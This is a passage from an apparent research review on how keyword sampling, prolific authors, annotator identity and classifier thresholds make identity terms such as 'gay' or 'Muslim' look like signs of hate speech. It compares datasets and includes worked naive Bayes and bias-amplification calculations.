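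*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between random comments and comments found by keyword, because the same annotators labeled both. It includes 3,200 YouTube comments from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria. For each country, 1,500 were random, 1,500 came from a keyword search, and 200 matched none of the keywords. Annotators marked whether a comment referred to gender and, if so, whether the reference was negative, neutral or positive.

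In the random comments, 18% of the references to gender were negative. Subtracting the random comments from the published totals leaves the others, nearly all of them found by keyword, and about 58% of those references were negative. So the search roughly tripled the apparent hostility of talk about gender, on the same platform and under the same guidelines. ("Negative" is broader than hate speech here. It includes a film fan's remark that a hard man doesn't cry.)

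Koch and colleagues' search method helps explain the gap. They expanded their keyword lists by asking a language model for terms related to "gender-based violence and gendered hate speech", and local reviewers checked the results. They also took at most 20 comments per keyword, so a rare insult could contribute as many comments as a common pronoun. They don't use the keyword sample to estimate how common hostility is, and they added the random sample because they expected this kind of bias.

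### Six datasets compared

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019), the best-known analysis of the problem, compares six public datasets. Three came from boosted random sampling: Founta and colleagues' tweets, Razavi and colleagues' small mixed collection, and a large set of Wikipedia comments from a Kaggle competition. The builders of the Wikipedia set had boosted it with comments by users blocked for personal attacks. The other three came from focused sampling: Waseem and Hovy's tweets, comments from Facebook pages that Kumar and colleagues chose by topic, and the collection of antisemitic and other texts that Warner and Hirschberg compiled for *Detecting Hate Speech on the World Wide Web* (2012).

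Wiegand and colleagues reduced every dataset to two labels, abusive and not abusive, and trained the same type of classifier on each. To measure how explicit the abuse was, they also counted how many of the abusive texts contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words.

| Dataset | Sampling | Texts | Abusive | Abusive texts with a lexicon word | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Kaggle) | boosted random | 312,737 | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
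| Founta and colleagues | boosted random | 59,357 | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi and colleagues | boosted random | 1,525 | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner and Hirschberg | focused | 3,438 | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | focused | 16,165 | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar and colleagues | focused | 15,000 | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

Explicit abuse should be easier to detect, since a classifier can learn the insults, and the scores do mostly fall as the share of explicit abuse falls. Waseem and Hovy's dataset is the exception. Fewer than half of its abusive tweets contain a lexicon word, yet the classifier scored 80.5 on it, almost nine points more than on Warner and Hirschberg's more explicit texts. Waseem and Hovy's dataset was also by far the most used in the field at the time, so many published results depended on it.

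Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by their PMI with the abusive label to see what the classifier might be using. In Founta and colleagues' tweets, the top ten were all swear words, slurs or insults, of which "idiot" was the mildest. In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the top ten were "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". Many tweets in this dataset were about women in sport, particularly whether women should commentate on football.

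The contrast is real, but boosting may have produced part of it. Every boosted tweet in Founta and colleagues' data had to contain an offensive word. If 3% of the random tweets were abusive and another 3% hateful, the top of their estimate, the random part would supply only about 3,100 of the roughly 8,400 abusive tweets in the version that Wiegand and colleagues used. Most of the rest would have come from the boosted part. Even a list of swear words can be tied to a group. Two of the top ten words are spellings of the N-word ending in "a", which African American authors appear to use to show solidarity, as Warner and Hirschberg had noted.

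Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive, so the false positive rate was at least 68%.

Removing 25 topic words, such as "announcer" and "football", lowered the F1 score from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing Waseem and Hovy's 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Some search terms had themselves become cues, with "WomenAgainstFeminism" associated with the abusive label and "gamergate" with the non-abusive label.

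A loss of six points is large for 25 words, about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The classifier still scored 74.7, so it did not depend on those words alone. But the remaining score may not come entirely from detecting abuse, because the researchers picked the 25 words from the top 100, an arbitrary cutoff, and expected more topic words below it.

Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, describe the general problem, known as topic bias. A topic that is not abusive in itself, such as sport, dominates the abusive texts but is rare in the neutral ones, so a classifier can separate the labels by topic. On this view, an identity term is one topic word among many, and "women" can become a sign of sexism in the same way as "football".

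### From "feminazi" to football

Waseem and Hovy documented their work in enough detail to trace how "sexist" acquired these associations. They first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and other terms relating to religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. In the results, they looked for expressions that recurred in hateful tweets and for users who posted many such tweets. One of the expressions was "#MKR", the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose viewers often made sexist remarks about the female contestants.

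The final search terms included "MKR", "feminazi", "WomenAgainstFeminism", "notallmen", "gamergate" and "victim card". Over two months, Waseem and Hovy retrieved 136,052 tweets and labeled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. Apart from "MKR", which refers to a cooking show, the terms that bring in tweets about women come mostly from arguments about feminism. Someone tweeting about her sister or her job is unlikely to use any of them.

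The ten most frequent words in Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets include "women", "girls" and "female", along with "#mkr" and "kat", the name of a contestant. Waseem and Hovy called this a sampling effect. They observed that nobody can discuss Islam without using the words most frequent in the racist tweets, such as "islam", "muslims" and "religion". Their classifier, which used short runs of letters, treated "wom", "girl" and "fem" as strong signs of sexism, and "musl" and "isla" as strong signs of racism.

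Prolific users are a likelier explanation for how football became a sign of sexism than the search terms alone, since none of the 17 terms concerns sport. Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts, with the display names "Yes You're Sexist" and "Male Tears #4648", had posted 1,320 and 948 of the sexist tweets, together more than 70% by their count. "Not", "sexist", "call" and "#notsexist" are also among the ten most frequent words under the sexist label, which suggests that many of the tweets use formulas such as "I'm not sexist, but" or "call me sexist, but". A complaint about a woman commentating on football fits these formulas well. If so, the subjects of two accounts' tweets largely determined which subjects the classifier associated with sexism.

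The racist tweets are concentrated among even fewer people. Nine users posted them all, and one, with the display name "Vile Islam", posted 1,915, or 99%. When a few people write most of the texts under one label, a classifier can learn their style and favorite subjects instead of what the label means, a problem called author bias. The association between "Muslim" and the racist label in this widely used dataset therefore reflects how one person wrote about Islam.

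Author bias can also make a new method look better than it is. Two research teams gave their classifiers information about each tweet's author and reported good results on this dataset. Wiegand and colleagues expected this information to help less in practice, because real abuse comes from far more than a handful of people. Wich and colleagues recommend ranking the authors in a dataset by how many of their texts have each label. This is easy when the dataset includes user names, but dataset creators often remove them to protect privacy.

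### "Jew" in texts from offensive websites

In Warner and Hirschberg's dataset, the choice of websites mattered more than the choice of words. The American Jewish Congress gave them 452 web addresses, obtained from researchers studying which sites advertisers might want to avoid. From these sites, Warner and Hirschberg extracted about 9,000 paragraphs containing words such as "jewish", "jew", "zionist", "rabbi" or "israel".

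None of the words in that list is hostile, and a search for them in newspapers or synagogue newsletters would have returned mostly harmless text. But Warner and Hirschberg searched sites that someone had already identified as offensive, so even the harmless paragraphs came from those sites. The dataset that Wiegand and colleagues analyzed contains 256 mentions of "Jew", and almost 80% of them are in abusive texts, although only 14.3% of all the texts are abusive.

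Warner and Hirschberg noticed the consequence in 2012, five years before Dixon and colleagues described theirs. Warner and Hirschberg's classifier labeled the sentence "What do knowledgeable jews say?" as antisemitic. They called this overfitting, meaning the model had learned accidental patterns in its training data, and said that more non-antisemitic examples containing "jews" would fix it.

Other cues in the dataset are less clearly accidental. The word most indicative of antisemitism was "television", and Wiegand and colleagues found "CBS" and "Hollywood" near the top of their own list. These words come from the conspiracy theory that Jews control the media, so they reflect what antisemites write about. They would still mislead a classifier in ordinary discussions of television.

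In a task that separated antisemitic paragraphs from all others, the word "black" was the strongest sign that a paragraph was not antisemitic, and a paragraph attacking Black people counted as a negative example. The association between a word and a label therefore depends on which texts the dataset builder uses as negative examples, as well as on which texts carry the label.

Names can also act as identity terms. Wiegand and colleagues report that common Arabic personal names, such as "Azan" and "Nahid", correlated strongly with abuse in Kumar and colleagues' dataset of Facebook comments.

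### Is it the sampling or the source?

A weakness of Wiegand and colleagues' comparison is that the six datasets differ in source as well as sampling. They come from Wikipedia, Twitter, Facebook and elsewhere, and people write differently on each. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effects of source and sampling by applying both sampling strategies to the same source.

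They used the Wikipedia comments from Kaggle and a larger Kaggle dataset of about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments. From each, they drew random subsets of 20,000 comments and subsets of the same size made up of comments containing topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". From the larger dataset, they also drew comments mentioning "Trump". They drew each kind of subset three times and averaged the results.

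| Source and selection | Abusive comments | F1 on abusive comments |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 9.5% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia, topic words | 6.2% | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments, random | 8.1% | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments, topic words | 9.3% | 28.9 |
| Civil Comments, "Trump" | 13.6% | 38.9 |

As in the earlier study, the classifier did worse on comments chosen by a broad set of topics. But scores on random subsets of Wikipedia and Civil Comments differed by 32 points, while the gaps between sampling strategies were 14 and 5 points. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the texts matters more than the sampling strategy. The choice of topic matters too, since scores were higher on the "Trump" comments than on the random ones.

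Razo and Kübler also questioned the measure of explicit abuse. The lexicon that Wiegand and colleagues used matched 77% of the harmless comments in the random Wikipedia subset. After three native speakers checked a smaller version of it, only 151 of its 551 words were kept, and the discarded words included "aloof" and "gossip". With the shorter list, 64% of the abusive comments in the random Wikipedia subset were explicit, compared with 65% in the topic subset. In Civil Comments, the topic subset had the higher share of explicit abuse. The link between focused sampling and implicit abuse in the six-dataset comparison may therefore depend a good deal on where the texts came from.

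Razo and Kübler's finding is a fair correction to any claim that sampling explains everything, but it doesn't refute the account of identity terms. They measured how well a classifier did and how explicit the abuse was, but not how strongly "muslim" or any other word was associated with the abusive label. Their topic sampling was also much milder than searching for "feminazi" or collecting texts from antisemitic websites. They applied neutral words to existing comments that had been collected without a topic filter, so the pool included harmless uses of "muslim". On Wikipedia, the comments with topic words were less abusive than average. Choosing texts by a group's name need not associate the name with abuse if the pool includes the name's ordinary uses.

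The source of the texts can create an association even if no one searches for group names. The extra comments in the Wikipedia data were chosen because blocked users wrote them, yet "gay" had a lift of 6 in Dixon and colleagues' comments from the same discussion pages. Editors there presumably rarely have reason to mention that they are gay, while vandals and angry users have long used the word as an insult.

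### Newer collections

Several dataset builders have since measured what their keywords miss. For their Nigerian dataset, Tonneau and colleagues listed 89 words associated with hate and 45 names for communities that are often its targets, including "Fulani", "Igbo", "Muslims" and "women". They used these lists to choose 1,607 tweets, about a third of which were hateful. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in this sample contained none of the listed words, compared with 93.8% of those in the random sample. The second figure is based on only 49 hateful tweets, but the difference is large. Someone who saw only the keyword sample would conclude that Nigerian hate speech nearly always uses a familiar slur or names a familiar group.

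The same researchers tried a way to find hate that depends less directly on a word list. They trained a classifier on the keyword sample, used it to score 100 million tweets, had people label 100 of the high-scoring tweets, and added these to the training data. After repeating this for 25 rounds, they had about 2,400 new tweets. A quarter were hateful, and 72.5% of the hateful ones contained none of the listed words, a large improvement on the keyword sample. But the method still starts from the original keywords, and a harmless tweet is unlikely to be selected unless the classifier scores it highly.

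The country a dataset builder chooses also determines which ordinary uses of a word are missing. Tonneau and colleagues found that a classifier trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you", because one of its words is spelled like an antisemitic slur. People collecting American hate speech would not have come across the greeting.

The groups researchers study also differ from those that attract the most hate. Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets of hate in their random tweets with those that academic datasets concentrate on. In two thirds of the 12 languages and countries, hate based on politics was much more common on Twitter than in the datasets. Hate based on gender was often more common on Twitter than in the datasets, and hate based on religion was often less common. In India, however, 41% of the hateful tweets were based on religion,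 and most of those were directed at Muslims. The comparison counts how many datasets cover each target, so it doesn't show how often a particular name appears under a label, but it does suggest that dataset builders have sought out religious hate more often than its frequency on Twitter would warrant.

Topic skew also appears in data for implicit hate, which uses no slurs. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that its test data is strongly skewed towards racism and hatred of Black people. Its classifier, built on a large language model, tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and to miss hateful ones in discussions of the American right. Topic bias would produce errors that follow topics in this way, even in a model trained on far more ordinary text than FastText was.

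A builder can enrich a dataset with abuse and still estimate the true frequencies if every text had a known, nonzero chance of selection. *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019) describes such a design. Starting from a random sample of Twitter, the researchers drew 500 tweets that automatic tools had marked as abusive or negative and 500 from the remainder. They gave each tweet a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection, so a tweet that was ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. With these weights, an estimate of P(abusive | "women") applies to the original sample of Twitter, although small samples make it imprecise. The method can't repair most keyword datasets, because tweets without the keywords had no chance of selection.

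## Studies of the people who assign the labels

Weighting can correct for how researchers chose the texts, but not for how annotators labeled them. If annotators call an insult hateful when it names Jews and merely rude when it names Christians, "Jews" will be associated with the hateful label even in a random sample. To test for this, a researcher would change only the group named in each text. Few studies of annotators do this. Most examine whether labels vary with the annotator's opinions or identity, which is easier to study.

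### Warmth and competence

Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, looked for the influence of stereotypes on individual annotators, on the final labels of a dataset and on classifiers trained with those labels. They used the Stereotype Content Model, a theory that the social psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002. According to the theory, stereotypes of groups vary mainly along two dimensions. Warmth is whether a group's members seem to have good intentions, and competence is whether they seem able to act on their intentions. An earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), lists examples from the United States:

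| | Seen as competent | Seen as less competent |
|---|---|---|
| Seen as warm | Christians, heterosexual people | elderly people, disabled people |
| Seen as cold | Asian people, rich people | homeless people, low-income Black people, Arabs |

These are common beliefs about the groups, not facts. According to a related theory, people tend to ignore groups they consider incompetent, so annotators might overlook attacks on those groups.

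### A survey of untrained annotators

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues recruited 1,228 American adults, stratified by age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and kept the 857 who passed a check that they understood the definition of hate speech. The participants rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims, women and liberals, from 1 to 8 on friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, which measured warmth, and on intelligence, which measured competence. They then labeled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group.

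When a participant rated a group one point higher on competence, they gave 3.0% more hate labels to the posts about it. Someone who would otherwise flag three of the seven posts would flag about 3.1. Going from the lowest competence rating to the highest would add only about 0.7 of a post. Warmth ratings made no significant difference.

Each extra point of competence also lowered the odds of disagreeing with other participants by 25.2%. But the formula printed in the paper counts agreements instead of disagreements, so if the researchers applied it as written, each extra point actually lowered the odds of agreeing.

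The survey can't show that stereotypes caused the labels. People who rate Muslims as intelligent may also differ from other people in politics or education, and either could affect what they call hateful. The researchers also chose posts that the original annotators had disagreed about, where opinions can affect the labels most. The posts about each group were different, so nobody labeled the same sentence with only the group's name changed.

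### Trained annotators and a whole corpus

The 56 posts came from the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of 27,665 posts. Eighteen annotators had labeled the corpus, with at least three labeling each post. These annotators, whom the paper calls experts, were undergraduate research assistants in psychology who had studied a coding manual and passed a test of about thirty messages.

The researchers had no stereotype ratings from these annotators, so they measured stereotypes from language. They used word vectors trained on Wikipedia to calculate how close each group's name was to 192 words for competence and 184 words for warmth. "Man" had the highest competence score, 0.22.

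Among the 5,535 posts that named a group, those naming groups with higher competence scores were less likely to have a hateful majority label, the opposite of the survey result (logistic regression coefficient −7.77, p = 0.025). The coefficient is for a one-point difference in competence, which is far larger than any realistic difference between groups. A difference of 0.1 would lower the odds of a hateful label by about 54% (95% confidence interval 9% to 77%). Warmth again had no significant relation to the label, although the annotators disagreed more about groups that scored low on either dimension.

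Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. The trained annotators, mostly young, educated and liberal, may have been especially alert to attacks on marginalized groups. Or Gab's users may have written more hate about groups of low standing. The corpus contains whatever people posted, unlike the survey, which had seven posts about every group.

Gab's users could explain the result without any annotator bias, and there is good reason to think they explain at least part of it. Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*, trained models to score how stereotypical a sentence is, and found that hateful comments from YouTube and Reddit scored higher than harmless ones. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, scored hateful sentences written by a language model for warmth and competence. Sentences about women and disabled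 people had the lowest competence scores, and those about gay people had the lowest warmth scores. Hateful writers use stereotypes, so a group's stereotype can predict the labels on text about that group even if the annotators hold no stereotypes themselves.

### The classifiers' errors

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then trained three kinds of classifier on the corpus, each 100 times on a random 80% of the posts, and counted the errors on the remaining posts separately for each group name. With BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of general text, the false positive ratio averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.03 for "Buddhist" to 1.00 for "bisexual". The paper is inconsistent about whether these ratios are shares of the harmless posts naming the group or of all posts naming it.

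BERT made 20.3% fewer false positives for each extra point in the competence score of the group a post named, and 8.4% fewer for each extra point in the group's warmth score. The other two classifiers showed weaker relationships in the same direction. Missed hate followed no consistent pattern. Two classifiers missed more of it when a post named a group with a low competence score, and the third missed less.

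The size of these effects depends on what a "point" is. If it is a full unit of the word-vector scores, which reach only 0.22 for competence, a realistic difference of 0.1 between two groups would change BERT's false positives by about 2%. The effect is substantial only if the researchers rescaled the scores first. The 100 runs reused the same posts, so the results are probably less certain than the very small p-values imply.

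The errors are also not enough to identify where the problem began, because the classifiers learned from the choice of posts and the labels at the same time, and BERT had also learned associations from its earlier training. The researchers judged errors against the annotators' majority votes, so a prediction that repeated a bias most annotators shared would not count as an error.

### Telling annotators who is speaking

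An experiment in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives better evidence about causes, though it concerns who wrote the tweet rather than which group it names. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 1,351 tweets under three conditions, and each tweet received five judgments per condition. One set of workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw the dialect a program had inferred and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race.

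Workers given neither dialect information nor race instructions answered that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% with the dialect information and 30.1% with the race instructions. Only the race instructions significantly reduced how often workers found the tweets offensive themselves.

The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so the information changed the labels. A label therefore depends partly on what the annotator knows about a text, and most datasets give annotators only the text. The experiment doesn't establish which labels are right, because about 75% of the workers were white, and some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

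### Mentions that annotators miss

Annotators can also miss references to a group. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, searched for such cases with an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records how concepts are related. The ontology has about 14,000 entries on gender, sex and sexual orientation. They applied it to 18,948 comments from a version of Civil Comments, none of which the annotators had linked to gender or sexual orientation.

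About 3% of the comments contained relevant terms (the paper gives the count as both 571 and 575). In one comment about gender dysphoria, the distress that many transgender people experience, none of the ten annotators saw a connection with LGBT people. In another, none of the four annotators marked "pansies", a homophobic slur.

The 3% figure is rough because the researchers don't report checking every match by hand. An early version of their method matched "serve" in a comment calling a political caucus unfit to serve. The final matches include a comment about abortion and rape that concerns gender as a topic more than it names a group. A group also counted as "missed" if fewer than half of the annotators had marked it, even if some had.

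When annotators miss a mention of a group, the comment's toxicity label doesn't change, but any count that relies on them to say whom a text is about is distorted. For example, if they recognize "gay" more reliably than "pansies", the count will understate hostility toward gay people.

### Annotators from inside and outside the group

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared annotators who belong to the group a post is about with annotators who don't. The researchers hired 828 people in the United States to label 6,822 posts about eight groups. Each post received six judgments, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

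Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. For posts about Muslims, outsiders' ratings were higher about as often as they were lower. If members' judgments are the standard, a dataset labeled mostly by outsiders would therefore overstate the toxicity of posts about some groups and understate it for others. However, a language model wrote the posts, and outsiders and members may disagree less, or differently, about posts by real users.

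Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analyzed about 136,000 labels that 8,472 people had given to real posts. For each pairing of an annotator trait with a target group, they compared the labels that annotators with and without the trait gave to the same posts. The labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 pairings (46%) at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1, and most of the differences were mild. Annotators did not reliably see more hate against their own group. Members labeled more hate than non-members did for 10 of the 29 groups tested and less for 6, with no significant difference for the rest.

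Other recent work agrees that annotators' identity matters but predicts individual labels poorly. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that annotators' ethnicity and gender are consistent sources of polarized labels, while *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, warns against assuming that a person will label as their group does on average. Wang and colleagues found no information on annotator demographics for 78 of the 135 datasets they surveyed, so nobody can check how identity affected the labels in those datasets.

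Small biases among annotators can matter because many posts are borderline. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain, a dataset with the labels "hateful", "offensive" and "normal". For example, three annotators might each have a 50% chance of calling a borderline post hateful, but a 60% chance if the post names a certain group. If they judge independently, the chance that a majority calls the post hateful rises from 50% to about 65%, so majority voting widens the difference from 10 points to about 15.

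### Language models as annotators

Dataset builders can increasingly use a language model instead of human annotators. If they do, every classifier trained on the model's labels learns its labeling tendencies.

Giorgi and colleagues tested whether a model could reproduce the variety of human judgments. They told Solar, a small open model, to answer as each of the human annotators, giving it that person's age, race, religion and other traits. Its labels differed significantly in only 65 of the 1,950 pairings (3.3%). In the 36 pairings where both the people and the model showed a bias, the strength and direction of their biases were essentially uncorrelated (r = −0.105). Three other small models gave similar results.

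Some prompts have larger effects. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that models label hate differently when told to adopt different Myers-Briggs personality types. *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) found notable mismatches between the labels that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two other models gave as a member of a vulnerable group and those they gave as an outsider. These results show how much a prompt can change the labels, but labels from a model with a persona are not a sample of labels from the people it imitates.

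Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without personas. They used a Rasch model, a statistical model that separates the properties of a text from those of the person or program rating it. For two neighboring answers on a scale, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

log odds of the more hateful answer = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold between the answers

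A "severe" rater here is one who needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful. The model has a separate term for the comment, so a rater doesn't look biased just because a group attracts very hateful comments. Researchers can then examine whether a rater's severity changes with the target group.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine models with human annotators on 5,990 comments, each with a target that at least 75% of its annotators agreed on. The models differed systematically from people in how they responded to the target's identity. They also differed in overall severity, and across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for judging a comment hateful (r = 0.52). However, these comparisons used hatefulness scores that came from human labels, so if people are too quick to see hate in comments about a certain group, a fairer model would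 look biased.

### When a difference between groups is legitimate

Someone could argue that annotators are not wrong to treat groups differently, because "They should be punished" is more threatening when it refers to people who already suffer attacks than when it refers to a powerful majority.

Henry, Butler and Brandt (2014), in *The influence of target group status on the perception of the offensiveness*, found that people consider slurs more offensive when the target has low status. To separate the effect of status from what people already know about real groups, they ran an experiment with an invented group. According to Scientific American's *What else can you expect from a crappo*, over 250 participants read about "creative developers", who were described as either well paid and influential at work or badly paid and unimportant. The difference in offensiveness seemed to arise because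 participants expected low-status targets to be more hurt.

In *Expression at the edge*, Abramitzky, Grossman and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the target of otherwise identical statements in a survey of 3,065 American students. Support for suspending or firing a professor was 33 percentage points higher when the statement was about Black people than when it was about white people, and 22 points higher when it was about Muslims. Most of the students (64%) said that rules on offensive speech should consider the target's identity.

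But wanting to punish speech is different from labeling it hate speech. The same researchers asked the hate speech question only about statements targeting Jews or Muslims, and the answers for the two groups differed by about 3 points. The wording mattered far more. About 11% of students considered it hate speech to call the group "not loyal", and 90% to call it the "root of all evil".

Differences between target groups also vary by country. For *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries the same hateful post and changed only the reason for the attack. Overall, 69% wanted the post removed or the account suspended when the attack was about gender, 72% when it was about sexual orientation and 74% when it was about ethnicity. In the United States, the range was wider, from about 48%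 for gender to 60% for ethnicity. An American team of annotators might therefore produce larger differences between target groups than a team from elsewhere.

Whether such differences count as bias depends on the guidelines. An annotator who excuses an insult because it targets white people has made a mistake if the guidelines protect every race equally, but not if they define hate speech as an attack on marginalized groups. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* treats the targeting of disadvantaged groups as a core feature of hate speech, but notes considerable disagreement over which groups count as disadvantaged.

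The argument from status is persuasive for hostile sentences, but it doesn't justify labeling "I am a gay man" as hateful, since that sentence threatens nobody. None of these experiments asked people to label harmless sentences that differed only in the group they named, although the proxy does the most harm with such sentences.

### How to separate labeling from sampling

A better experiment would use sentence templates with a blank for the group. Jin and colleagues tested classifiers with 333 such templates, each filled in turn with seven group names, and researchers could give the same sentences to people. Each annotator should see only one version of a template, chosen at random, so that they don't notice the comparison and try to be consistent. The templates should include harmless, ambiguous and hostile sentences, and the guidelines should say whether a group's status matters. Any systematic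 difference between versions would then come from the labeling. The researchers would need roughly 1,600 independent labels per group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points between two groups when about half the labels are hateful.

To measure how much labeling contributes to the association in a real dataset, which templates can't show, researchers could collect a random sample and a keyword sample from the same platform and have annotators label each text either as written or with the group's name hidden. If, for example, they labeled 60% of the keyword texts naming Muslims hateful as written and 55% with the name hidden, the name would account for five percentage points. With the name hidden, the difference between the two samples in the share labeled hateful would show the effect of the keyword search. Koch and colleagues have done part of this by having the same annotators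 label both their random and their keyword comments.

Hiding a group's name from annotators sometimes removes information they need. "They belong in the kitchen" is sexist if "they" refers to women but harmless if it refers to chefs. Researchers would have to separately analyze sentences that are hateful partly because of the group they name.

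## How a classifier learns the association and can exaggerate it

With either skewed sampling or skewed labeling, too few of the training texts that mention a group are labeled harmless. A classifier is trained only on the texts and their labels, so it can't distinguish between the two causes. How much it relies on the group's name depends on the word counts, the rest of the text and the threshold for flagging.

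### A classifier small enough to compute by hand

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, works directly from word counts. It starts with the odds that any comment is toxic and multiplies them by one factor for each word in the comment:

odds of toxic = P(toxic) ÷ P(not toxic) × [P(word | toxic) ÷ P(word | not toxic)] for each word

The factor in square brackets is the word's likelihood ratio. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another within each label.

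The Wikipedia figures from Dixon and colleagues are enough to work out the result for "gay", again assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic:

1. The starting odds are 9.6 ÷ 90.4 = 0.106.
2. "Gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, so it appears in about 0.235% of non-toxic comments.
3. Its likelihood ratio is 3 ÷ 0.235 = 12.8.
4. The new odds are 0.106 × 12.8 = 1.36, a probability of 58%.

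If the other words in "I am a gay man" are equally common under both labels, they leave the odds unchanged, and a classifier with a 50% threshold flags the sentence.

"Muslim" has a likelihood ratio of 2.2, which raises the probability from 9.6% to only 19%. A word needs a ratio of about 9.4 to move a comment past 50% alone, but "Muslim" can do so in combination with another cue. If a comment's only other cue is a word with a ratio of 5, the probability is 35% without "Muslim" and 54% with it.

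Rounding could change the result for "gay". If the 3% were really 2.5%, the probability would be 48%, just under the threshold.

The independence assumption can also inflate a score. "Homosexual" has a ratio of about 5.9, so a comment with both "gay" and "homosexual" gets a score of 89%. But people who use one of these words are probably more likely to use the other, so the second word should raise the score by less than it does.

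### How a threshold turns 58% into 100%

About 640 of the training comments contained "gay", and by this estimate about 370 of them were toxic. A model that uses only that word gives each of the 640 a score of 0.58, which is accurate as a probability. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all of them. The share of these comments labeled toxic rises from 58% in the data to 100% in the predictions, which is an extreme case of bias amplification.

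Flagging everything also gives this model its highest possible accuracy, with about 270 mistakes. Flagging a random 58% of the comments would match the proportion in the data but result in about 310 mistakes.

The same threshold removes the association for "Muslim", because the model gives each of the roughly 130 comments a score of 0.19 and flags none. If a moderator lowered the threshold to 0.15 to catch more abuse, the model would flag all of them.

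Real classifiers have other cues, and better cues reduce the effect. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived a formula for the most accurate possible classifier when the cues follow bell curves with the same spread under both labels:

share labeled toxic = 1 − (1 − p) Φ(β + D/2) − p Φ(β − D/2), with β = −ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ D

Here p is the true toxic share, D is the distance between the average toxic text and the average harmless one in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their formula concerns a whole dataset, but it can also describe just the comments that contain one term:

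| Strength of the other cues (D) | "Gay" comments flagged (58% toxic) | "Muslim" comments flagged (19% toxic) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 74% | under 1% |
| 1 | 63% | 5% |
| 2 | 59% | 15% |

When the rest of the text predicts the label well, both figures approach the true share. The exaggeration is therefore worst for short or ambiguous texts, where the name is the classifier's main evidence.

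Leino and colleagues also found a kind of exaggeration that better training could remove. They generated artificial data in which the two labels were equally common, but many more weak cues pointed to one label than to the other. Classifiers trained on 100 to 1,000 examples gave the weak cues too much weight and predicted the label with more cues too often. The effect shrank as the training set grew. A term like "Muslim" on Wikipedia is a weak cue with few examples, so a classifier could give it too much weight as well, although the experiment did not involve identity terms.

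### Why models that read context can still rely on the word

Most classifiers since naive Bayes learn by correcting errors. Logistic regression, for example, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a text. During training, a word's weight changes in proportion to this sum over the texts that contain it:

sum of (label − predicted score), where the label is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless

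During training, toxic texts that contain an identity term raise the term's weight, and harmless ones lower it. Unless the developer penalizes large weights, training settles when the average score of the texts containing the term equals the share of them that are toxic.

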